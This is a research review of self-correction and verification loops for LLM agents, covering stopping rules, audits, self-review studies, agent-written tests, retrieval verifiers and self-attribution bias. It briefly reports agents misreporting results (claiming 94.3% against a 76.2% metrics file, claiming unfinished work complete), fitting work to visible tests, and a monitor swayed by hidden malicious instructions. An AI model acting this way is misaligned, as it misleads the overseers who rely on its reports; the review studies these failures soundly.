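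The proposed rule decides separately for each draft whether to run another round of revision. A checking model votes eight times on whether the current draft is valid, and the harness uses the votes and the checker's known error rates to estimate the probability *b* that the draft is right. If *r* is the chance that a round fixes a wrong draft and *h* is the chance that it spoils a right one, the expected gain from another round is (1 − *b*)*r* − *bh*. The agent continues only while this gain is positive, which means while *b* is below *r*/(*r* + *h*). In the experiments, that threshold ranged from 95% where repair worked well to 29% where it mostly did damage. A draft that is 80% likely to be right should therefore go through another round under the 95% threshold but be output unchanged under the 29% threshold.

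In a setting designed to make repair harmful, five compulsory rounds of repair reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. The stopping rule reached 72.2% with an average of 0.72 repairs per problem. It mostly prevented damage, since its 2.2-point gain over no repair was not statistically significant. In a setting favourable to repair, five compulsory rounds did best, at 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for the stopping rule and 74.0% for no repair.

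In the harmful setting, repair turned a right answer into a wrong one at some point on 55% of the problems, and the checker accepted 24% of those damaging repairs by majority vote. An agent that stops as soon as its draft passes would have delivered some of these wrong answers with no error on record.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler safeguard for checkers that barely distinguish correct drafts from incorrect ones. The agent keeps its earlier draft unless the revision wins at least five more of the eight votes than the draft. With one such checker, the agent's accuracy fell to 22.3% under their estimated stopping rule because the rule's estimates of the checker's error rates were wrong. With the safeguard, accuracy was 79.3%, close to the 80.3% without repair.

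### SAVeR

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller implementation of the loop, called Self-Audited Verified Reasoning (SAVeR). It is designed to check an agent's intermediate conclusions before the agent acts on them or stores them in memory. The audit examines whether the evidence and earlier steps support each conclusion. Although the paper describes its aim as "faithful" reasoning, the audit does not establish whether the written reasoning actually produced the answer.

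SAVeR starts with four candidate lines of reasoning, which the model writes as different personas. One persona might estimate a figure from assumptions, while another looks for a source first. The method then uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives more weight to sets of dissimilar items, to select two of the four for auditing. Dissimilar candidates are more useful to audit because two near-copies would probably share the same mistake. In the model's standard form, two equally good candidates with a similarity *s* between 0 and 1 have a weight proportional to 1 − *s*², so a pair with similarity 0.3 is almost five times as likely to be chosen as a pair with similarity 0.9.

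The audit checks for six types of violation and links each one it finds to a specific step. The agent then makes the smallest edit that removes the violation, and another audit checks the result against acceptance criteria. This cycle can repeat for up to ten rounds. Small edits should limit the break rate because they leave most of the reasoning unchanged.

Yuan and colleagues use the example of a question about how many people an arena can seat. In one candidate, the agent estimates from similar arenas that the figure is between 3,500 and 4,000 and settles on 3,700. The audit flags this step as an unjustified inference. In another candidate, the agent identifies the right arena but quotes no sentence that gives its seated capacity, so the audit flags a missing precondition. The repair replaces the guess with the exact number from a retrieved source and attaches the sentence as evidence.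 The agent writes the number to its memory only after another audit.

The main tests used question-answering benchmarks such as HotpotQA that require combining facts from more than one article. With the model LLaMA-3.1-8B, 24.9% of ordinary step-by-step reasoning traces on HotpotQA contained no violations. A debate between several agents raised this to 36.7%, and SAVeR raised it to 81.4%. On two other benchmarks of the same kind, SAVeR reached 72.3% and 69.4%, compared with 17.4% and 13.3% for step-by-step reasoning.

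Yuan and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time. On HotpotQA the results were:

| Version | Traces with no violations | Violations per trace | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAVeR | 81.4% | 0.37 | 43.7% |
| Without personas | 74.6% | 0.49 | 43.2% |
| Without selection for diversity | 71.5% | 0.64 | 43.3% |
| Without auditing | 42.7% | 1.37 | 43.8% |
| Without repair | 33.7% | 1.56 | 44.0% |

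Repair accounts for most of the improvement in the reasoning, but the agent gave the exact expected answer slightly more often without it. The 0.3-point difference is small enough to be chance. The method more than doubled the share of clean traces but left accuracy about the same, so it did not make the agent more reliable at answering. Many violations may not affect the answer. For example, a model that guesses the arena's capacity correctly scores the same as one that looks it up. Repair may also have fixed some answers and broken about as many. Total accuracy cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

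Clean reasoning may still be useful. A reviewer can check an answer that quotes its source more quickly than a lucky guess, and an agent that stores guesses in its memory may build on them later. The experiments did not measure either benefit.

The 81.4% also calls for some caution, because the same audit protocol guided the repairs and scored the result. An agent that revises until it passes an audit will naturally score well on that audit. If the protocol misses a kind of error, those errors are neither repaired nor counted in the score. Every method was scored with the same protocol, but SAVeR still had an advantage because only it could revise against that protocol. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) state in the paper's *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they used no human annotators. A sample of traces marked by people who had not seen the audit would show how much of the improvement is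 real.

All three models that Yuan and colleagues tested were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and got fewer than half of the answers right. Their results are weak evidence about an agent that gets 95% right, because that agent gives a self-check far fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break.

### What each round costs

Every round of checking adds model calls, and each call usually has to reread the draft and its evidence. If each draft, audit and repair in SAVeR takes one call, then four drafts followed by ten rounds of audit and repair on two candidates take 44 calls, compared with one for a plain answer. Most questions should need fewer rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the loop takes more computation than a single pass or a light revision, especially for short chains of reasoning, and that SAVeR cannot adjust the depth of its checks to the difficulty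 of the question.

Checking can still take a lot of compute when the loop stops early. Wu and colleagues' proposed rule needed only 0.72 repairs per problem, but with eight votes in every round it needed about 14 checking calls. It also requires calibration, for which they used up to 300 labelled examples of drafts before and after repair.

Meanwhile, each round helps less than the one before. For the agent that starts at 80% with a fix rate of 25% and a break rate of 5%, a first revision of 1,000 invoices produces ten more correct entries, or one for every 100 revisions. The second round needs about 143 revisions for each additional correct entry, and the third about 204. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports an even steeper decline in experiments with up to five passes, where almost no new information appeared after the first revision.

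Zhang proposes subtracting a penalty for computing from the value of a revision and weighting breaks differently from fixes, although the experiments weight the two equally and set the penalty to zero. The weighting can reverse the decision. In the first round, the invoice agent fixes 50 entries and breaks 40, a net gain of ten. If breaking a correct entry does twice as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, perhaps because nobody will check it again, the same round is a net loss equivalent to 30 entries.

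The self-check that uses the least computation relies on an ordinary program to determine when to prompt the model again. *SAVER* (2026), a different method from SAVeR, does this for models that describe changes between images. Rules list the evidence that each kind of claim needs, such as an object's name, colour or position. A program searches the answer for matching words and prompts the model again only if some are missing, so a complete answer adds no model calls. The program cannot check whether a stated colour is correct.

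## Can a model find its own mistakes without new information?

Asking a model to re-read its own draft is the easiest check to add to an agent, because it needs no tools, tests or second model. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it works. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The model received no new evidence between rounds, a setup called intrinsic self-correction. Revision raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested similar loops on reasoning problems and found that accuracy usually fell.

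The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because most of the gains in *Self-Refine* came from tasks such as writing dialogue and making code more readable. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies in 74.6% of cases and its first replies in 25.4%. On school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback said everything looked good on 94% of the mathematics problems. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues concluded that the model could not reliably tell whether its mathematics contained an error.

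### How the answer key inflated early results

Some earlier papers had also reported large gains on reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues traced the gains of two methods, RCI and Reflexion, to the rule for ending the loop. After each attempt, the experimenters' program compared the answer with the correct one and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. Right answers were never revised, so the break rate was zero by design and accuracy could not fall.

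Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help, for at most two rounds. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revision with the answer key | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
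| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Guessing would have produced much of the apparent gain on CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question. A program that is told its answer is wrong, then guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried, would find the right one within two guesses half the time. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached. The last column is the relevant one for a working agent, because it has no answer key.

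The wording of the review prompt explains part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 was told to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some, and Huang and colleagues suggest that such a prompt pushes the model towards another plausible option. They also tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by only half a point, but none of the wordings they tried raised accuracy.

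Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in a *Self-Refine* task that had the model write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. In the original experiment, revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without revision, and revising those drafts lowered it to 75.1%. Likewise, a developer who wants the exchange rate to carry today's date should say so in the first prompt before measuring how much revision helps.

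A fair comparison also has to give both methods the same number of model calls. Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which copies of one model criticise each other's answers, with a majority vote among independent answers. With nine responses per problem for each method, debate got 83.0% of GSM8K right and the majority vote got 88.2%.

### Where a second look helps

More recent evidence is more favourable, at least for some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks, which included logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions, expert-level exam questions and three word games. Each model answered and then reviewed its own answer without tools, labels or human feedback. Revision significantly improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark.

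The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. In these, the model gets a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false" and must set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

Rereading an answer works well for SAT problems because checking an assignment is far easier than finding one. A model may have to search through many combinations to find an assignment, but it can check one by looking for a clause that fails. If every clause is satisfied, the assignment needs no change. Otherwise, the failed clause gives the model a specific reason to revise, even without new information.

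The exam questions, which come from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, offer no such test. The published counts yield these fix and break rates:

| Model | SAT: fix rate | SAT: break rate | Exam: fix rate | Exam: break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
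| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

(The Gemini Pro row combines Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.)

All five models scored higher on the exam after revision, although only two of the gains were statistically significant. Four of them also changed more than half of their right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 22 right answers out of 200. During revision it lost 17 of those and corrected 22 wrong answers, which left it with 27. This looks much like guessing twice, and the score rose only because the model had so few right answers to lose.

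Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate 23 sub-tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark, on how easy their answers were to verify and how much reasoning they needed. Sub-tasks with higher ratings tended to have larger average gains, with rank correlations of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while movie recommendations, which scored low on both ratings, lost 4.3. But for Gemini 3 Pro Preview alone, the correlation between gain and verifiability was only 0.13, so the pattern may be weaker in strong models.

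The word games show that a model can also revise too readily. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. A model that replaces almost all its clues is hardly using the check to decide which ones to keep. But a high revision rate isn't always harmful. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose.

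Two gaps in the experiment make the SAT gains hard to interpret. The review prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, and the first prompt did not, so some of the gain may come from the better instruction. Stav and colleagues checked that their review prompts added no task information or constraints, but telling the model how to check can also help. They also didn't include a baseline that used the same number of model calls. The practical value for SAT is small, because an ordinary program can check every clause without error.

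The result matters more for criteria the agent can check against text it already has. If the rate file in the invoice example shows its date, the agent can find the evidence against 1.05 in its prompt just by comparing two dates. Re-reading the file cannot reveal that the rate is old if the file has no date.

### How often do revisions break right answers?

Zhang's September 2026 study covers more models, and its results are less encouraging. It tests 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and on a causal-reasoning benchmark (Corr2Cause). Requiring models to revise their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model settings: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

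The same fix rate led to a large gain in accuracy in one case and a small loss in another, depending on how many answers were right at the start. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ both fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started with only 17.4% of its answers right, so it gained 25.5 points even though it changed 19.1% of those right answers to wrong ones. The 70B model started with about 89% right, so it lost 1.1 points even though it changed only 5.4% of them to wrong ones.

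The small model's gain is somewhat suspect. Its score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics, where the older GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in tests by Huang and colleagues. Some of Zhang's runs capped output length, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the cap in about half of its first attempts on GSM8K. If a second pass mainly made up for a first attempt that ran out of space, the gain would still look like self-correction.

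Keeping a model's first answer by default doesn't by itself fix its mistakes. In one GSM8K run, the harness kept OLMo-3-7B's first answer unless the model explicitly changed it. The model got 786 of 1,319 answers wrong and corrected none of them. It also didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy stayed the same.

Zhang also gave 11 models five different review instructions on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed the models harder to switch led to additional changes, more of which made right answers wrong than corrected wrong ones.

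Zhang's gates, which are programs trained to choose which answers to revise, can limit such losses, but they can also block useful revisions. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with a gate. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the gate added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising every answer.

Zhang then let a selector choose one policy for each model and task: keep every first answer, revise every answer or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 settings, the chosen policy was still less accurate than the model's first answers. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm for every setting that the gate was built without the test questions. The results suggest that a gate is most useful where revising every answer lowers accuracy, as on BoolQ, but a developer would need labelled examples from the agent's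 own work to know whether that happens there.

### Why a model misses its own errors

A model that checks its own draft can repeat the assumptions it made when writing it. If the bookkeeping agent treats the rate file as current when it makes an entry, it will probably do so again when it reviews the entry. A second reading is better at catching slips, such as a misplaced digit, because the model would usually get the calculation right on a second try.

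Suppose 20 invoices are wrong, eight because of slips and 12 because of a false assumption. If the check catches six of the slips and none of the other 12 errors, it finds 30% of the errors. A better model might make only two slips but still get the same 12 invoices wrong. If the check still caught three-quarters of the slips, it would find about 11% of the errors.

This would explain Li's (2026) finding, summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors are deeper. The counts from Stav and colleagues only partly support this finding. On the open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed about 9% of its errors, while the four weaker models fixed 14% to 24%. On the multiple-choice questions from the same benchmark, Gemini fixed 25%, more than three of the four weaker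 models.

Models can also miss errors that they have the knowledge to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same error, in the simplest cases the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Models that corrected the error in the user's message often failed to correct it in their own reply.

Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

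blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but only 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the commercial models on which the test could be run.

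The likely cause is the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. The typical example in the ordinary datasets contained none, because people who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models could correct the error but tended not to start a correction unprompted.

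But every test case contained an error, so the experiment does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. The errors also came from outside the models. For mistakes that models had made themselves, Tsui could establish only that they caught 4.3% to 10.8% when the mistakes appeared in a user's message. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the others wherever they appeared, or may have had it and failed to use it.

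A harness could still use the effect by starting a new conversation and presenting the draft as someone else's work. This requires one extra call but no second model. However, if the model becomes more critical of correct drafts as well as incorrect ones, the break rate could rise along with the fix rate.

Planted errors and natural ones also differ in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into that chain. On GSM8K, three DeepSeek-R1 models reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected the error in less than 6%.

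The models also recovered silently on new problems that they could not have memorised, and when the harness hid the question so that they had to rely on the faulty reasoning. The resulting trace is misleading because the mistake appears uncorrected even though the answer is right.

Silent recovery almost disappeared when the reasoning went wrong by itself, occurring in at most 1.9% of all samples. Most samples contained no error, so a fairer measure counts only those in which the reasoning was wrong. The models recovered in between 0% and about 11% of these, depending on the model and benchmark. Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well an agent would catch its own, because a planted false sum contradicts what the model would normally write, while a natural error is something the model itself produced as the likely next step.

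### Can training teach a model to check itself?

Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, Tsui reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Qwen3-14B recovered from planted errors in 11.7% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning mode off raised the rate from 11.7% to 86.8%, so prompting the model to reconsider seems to account for much of reasoning mode's benefit.

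Training a model to solve problems doesn't necessarily make it a better judge of solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the two skills separately in small Qwen2.5 models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards desired outputs. They rewarded one version of each model for solving mathematics problems correctly and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right.

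In the judging version, a program labelled each solution by comparing it with the reference answer, and every training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Without that balance, a model that solves most problems could earn a high reward by approving every solution.

Before training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly judged 45.6% of solutions written by another model. Training on solutions left this at 46.0%, while training on judgement raised it to 62.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training gave nearly equal results, 68.8% and 69.5%, so the advantage of training on judgement may shrink as models get larger.

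Training on judgement also improved the models' own solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 38.4% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the version trained on solutions, and used about a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think that a model with better judgement runs fewer checks that change nothing. Their method needs problems with known answers, so a company could build a training set from past invoices that an accountant has corrected, but building one for open-ended research would be harder.

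Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to revise their answers. Zhang describes two such methods. SCoRe trains a model to correct its answer over several turns, and S²R rewards both checking and correcting. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024), had already concluded that large-scale fine-tuning can make self-correction work. A model trained this way still receives no new information when it checks its work, but it has learned from many examples with known answers.

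Phan and colleagues used a method that needs no training. They compared a model's internal activity when it silently recovered from a planted error with its activity when it reasoned correctly from the start, and took the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it worked made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers don't have for most commercial models.

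### Adding an audit prompt to a reasoning model

A reasoning model may already have checked its work several times before an agent's developer asks for an audit. Training can make this built-in checking effective, but an added audit prompt may not be worthwhile because the model may have already fixed the easy mistakes.

A model that already answers most problems correctly can have little to gain from revision. In Zhang's GSM8K run, Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered 1,220 of 1,319 problems correctly before the added revision and 1,216 afterwards. The revision fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27%) but broke 31 of its 1,220 right ones (2.5%). Many of its chains of thought had hit the output limit, so the result may not hold for a model that can finish its reasoning. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters, by contrast, gained 6.5 points on the same benchmark.

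Stav and colleagues also tested a stronger and more recent model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, although Google withdrew it while they were still running their experiments. Besides the three-point gain on SAT, its score rose from 80.9% to 82.3% on the open-ended reasoning questions, which was statistically significant, and from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice questions, which was not. Its break rates were low, at 0.5% and 3.5%, so the added review did little harm.

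The review also gained few right answers for the number of model calls it used. On roughly 500 open-ended questions, it fixed about nine answers and broke two. Each question needed one extra call to criticise the answer and another to revise it, so the net gain of seven right answers took about 1,000 calls, or more than 140 per answer. Using the same number of calls for independent attempts followed by a vote might have worked better, but Stav and colleagues left that comparison for future work.

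## Do checks by tools, tests or another model work better?

An external check can catch errors that re-reading misses, because it adds information the first model lacked or because it makes different mistakes. In the invoice example, re-reading an undated rate file won't show that 1.05 is old, but a query to a bank's rate service would return 1.10. A second model that reads the same file gets no new information, but it might flag the missing date when the first model did not.

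A checker is less useful the more errors it shares with the author. Let *s* be the fraction of the author's errors that the checker is bound to repeat, and *m* the fraction of the remaining errors that it misses. In total, the checker misses *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* of the author's errors. If *m* is 10%, it misses 10% of them when *s* is zero and 64% when *s* is 60%. A developer who tests the checker on another author's errors will measure something close to *m* and overlook *s*.

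The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion on three reasoning and planning tasks. Models that criticised their own answers often did worse than models that just answered. Performance improved with a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct answers. The critique was unnecessary, because the model could guess many times and the verifier could pick a correct guess. Most of an agent's work has no sound verifier, so developers have to use weaker checks.

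### Rules and records

A deterministic rule gives the same verdict on the same input, and it works best on claims that can be checked against a record. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes a research agent that reports 94.3% accuracy when its metrics file shows 76.2%. A program can compare the two numbers and block the report. The model could have read the same information itself, but the program makes the comparison every time.

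Such mismatches also appeared in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. Both the builders and the agents they built claimed to have completed work when their own records showed they had not.

A harness can also prevent some errors by controlling where information comes from. Google Research's *Science One Framework* keeps the raw experimental results in a read-only record and takes every reference in a paper from a search of the Semantic Scholar database instead of the model's memory. The search should rule out invented references, although a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. Rules also cover only the errors that someone anticipated, so a developer who never considered that exchange rates go out of date won't have written a rule to check their age.

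### Tests that agents write and tests that people supply

A program's tests give repeatable results too. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats the results of a fixed set of tests as almost free of noise, whereas a loop tends towards self-confirmation when its verifier closely resembles the agent whose work it checks. But a test can be wrong in the same way every time. If the bookkeeping agent writes a test that requires 1,240 euros to convert to 1,302 dollars, its incorrect entry of 1,302 dollars will pass.

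Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined whether the tests that agents write help them. They analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with separate tests that check whether the agent's fix works. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% of the issues and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

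A comparison between models can't show what the tests did for either one. Chen and colleagues therefore asked two models to write new test files and two others not to, and compared each with its earlier runs on the same issues:

| Model | New instruction | Issues where the model changed its habit as asked | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
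| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved issues was statistically significant. The two models that stopped writing tests made substantial savings but solved slightly fewer issues. For Kimi, the plausible change in the share of issues solved ranges from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests were worthless. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests and try out code, so the experiment measures the value of new test files and provides little evidence about the value of running code.

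On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it solved 28 that it had previously failed and failed 49 that it had previously solved, a worse result than its overall total suggests. However, its successful first runs had included tests more often than its failed ones, so this group contains a disproportionate share of issues that it had solved the first time. Some of those would probably have failed on a second attempt even if it had kept writing tests.

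The content of the test files may explain the small effect. On the issues it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 print statements and only five assertions, which check a condition automatically. The model that wrote the code has to judge for itself whether a printed value is correct. Across the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, more than half of the assertions required an exact value. If the agent has misunderstood the issue, it may get that value wrong too.

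A harness can evaluate tests by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether they fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses these mutation checks to grade the tests that agents write, and finds that better models write fewer, more precise tests. Mutation checks catch tests that pass no matter what the code does, but a test that expects 1,302 dollars would pass the check even if that amount is wrong, because the test fails when the calculation changes.

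Tests written by a program's maintainers differ from tests that agents write for themselves, because they contain information about what the program should do. *TDFlow* (2025) gives agents the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. This makes the task easier, and the results are not evidence about agent-written tests. Existing tests also protect features that the agent wasn't asked to touch. *TDAD* (2026) cites a study of about 33,000 code changes that agents proposed on GitHub, in which failed automated checks and damage to working features were among the most common reasons for rejection.

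Even good tests become less useful once the agent can see them. The builders in AgentSWE often fitted their work to the visible cases and then failed on new ones. Developers who supply tests should hide some from the agent for a final check.

### Retrieved evidence

For factual claims, the equivalent of a test is a source. Marin (2026), in *Design Loops, Not Prompts*, compared a check against a source with self-critique. His verifier uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so that texts with similar wording and subject matter point in similar directions. The main measure is a ratio of two angles:

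grounding index = (angle between answer and question) / (angle between answer and source)

An index above 1 means the answer is closer to the source than to the question. An answer that mostly rephrases the question scores below 1. The verifier combines this index with a second measure of whether the step from question to answer points in the direction typical of well-supported answers.

Marin had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 120 questions. When the verifier flagged an answer, the harness gave Claude the source and prompted it to rewrite the answer, for up to three rounds. GPT-5.5 then judged the final answers.

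| Method | Did Claude get the source? | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory | No | 40.0% |
| Self-critique | No | 43.3% |
| Embedding-based verifier | Only after a flag | 19.2% |
| One answer with the source | Yes, from the start | 5.8% |

The verifier roughly halved the share of hallucinated answers, while self-critique made no significant difference. Marin states that only the verifier's loop had access to the source, so the result shows that outside information helps, but not whether a geometric check is better than a model's judgement. A self-critique loop with the same source would have been a fairer comparison. When the source was already available, giving it to the model at the start worked far better than either loop.

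The verifier also appears to have missed many errors. The error rate fell from 40.0% to 19.2%. If rewrites with the source were wrong 5.8% of the time, like answers written with the source from the start, and no rewrite spoiled a right answer, the verifier flagged only about 55% of the wrong drafts.

It had looked much better in a preliminary test, with an AUROC of 0.949. The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test used wrong answers that ChatGPT had written on request. Marin's earlier paper, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (2026), warns that such text carries traces of the instruction to be wrong, which a detector can pick up without detecting the error itself.

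In the same paper, Marin explains that the method can't catch a wrong answer that shares its subject and form with the right one. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might answer "Sydney" or "Canberra", and the two answers lie in nearly the same direction from the question. On a benchmark of truthfulness, the verifier's AUROC was about 0.48, no better than chance. The verifier would probably accept a ledger note with 1.05 as readily as one with 1.10, although an ordinary program could tell the two numbers apart. Marin also reports that an early run with a different model and configuration did not show the same gain.

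*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), a smaller experiment, found no clear advantage for evidence-based checking. It compared a critic modelled on Self-Refine with a multi-agent system that ties every assertion to a 120-character excerpt. The hallucination rate was 21.7% for the multi-agent system and 25.9% for the critic, a difference that chance could easily produce with 38 and 34 cases. The excerpts still help readers locate errors, even if they don't make the answers more accurate.

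When no available evidence supports the draft, *GSAR* (2026) limits how often an agent may replan its search. Once the agent reaches the limit, the system returns the report flagged as degraded. The user of the invoice agent would then see an entry with an unconfirmed rate instead of one that looks finished.

### Leniency towards one's own work

Many agents have no tests or sources to check part of their work against, so they rely on a model's judgement. Having the same model judge its own work in the same conversation works poorly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated actions in two settings. In one, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model rated it in the same reply that produced it.

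Models tended to rate the same action more favorably when it appeared as their own. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, its scores separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch from the previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that resulted from following malicious instructions hidden in the code.

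Telling the model that it had written the action had little effect. The bias came from the action's position in the conversation. It was strongest when the model itself had just produced the action, and much weaker or absent when the action came from another model or a person. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of actions from other sources will therefore overestimate how well it works. Letting the models reason more did not reliably help.

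These results favour presenting the draft in a new conversation, as does Tsui's work on the self-correction blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias raised the ratings of wrong patches more than those of right ones, so removing it should expose more errors without many more false alarms. They measured how well models detect bad work but did not test whether the models then repaired it.

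Starting a new conversation doesn't stop a model from preferring its own style. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares model judges' preferences with those of people and six unrelated judges. For most pairs, the judge favoured answers from its own model or model family more than the people and the other judges did.

### Separate evaluators in long-running agents

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the same leniency in an engineering report on agents that build whole applications. Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote the report according to InfoQ (2026), found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. He added a separate evaluator agent, which opened the application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would and graded it against agreed criteria, including 27 for one stage of a build.

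The evaluator was also Claude, and at first it would find real problems, decide they were minor and approve the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its instructions, repeating this several times before he considered the grading reasonable. He still found this far easier than making the building agent critical of its own work. Much of the benefit may have come from the browser, because clicking a button can show that it is broken when reading the code may not.

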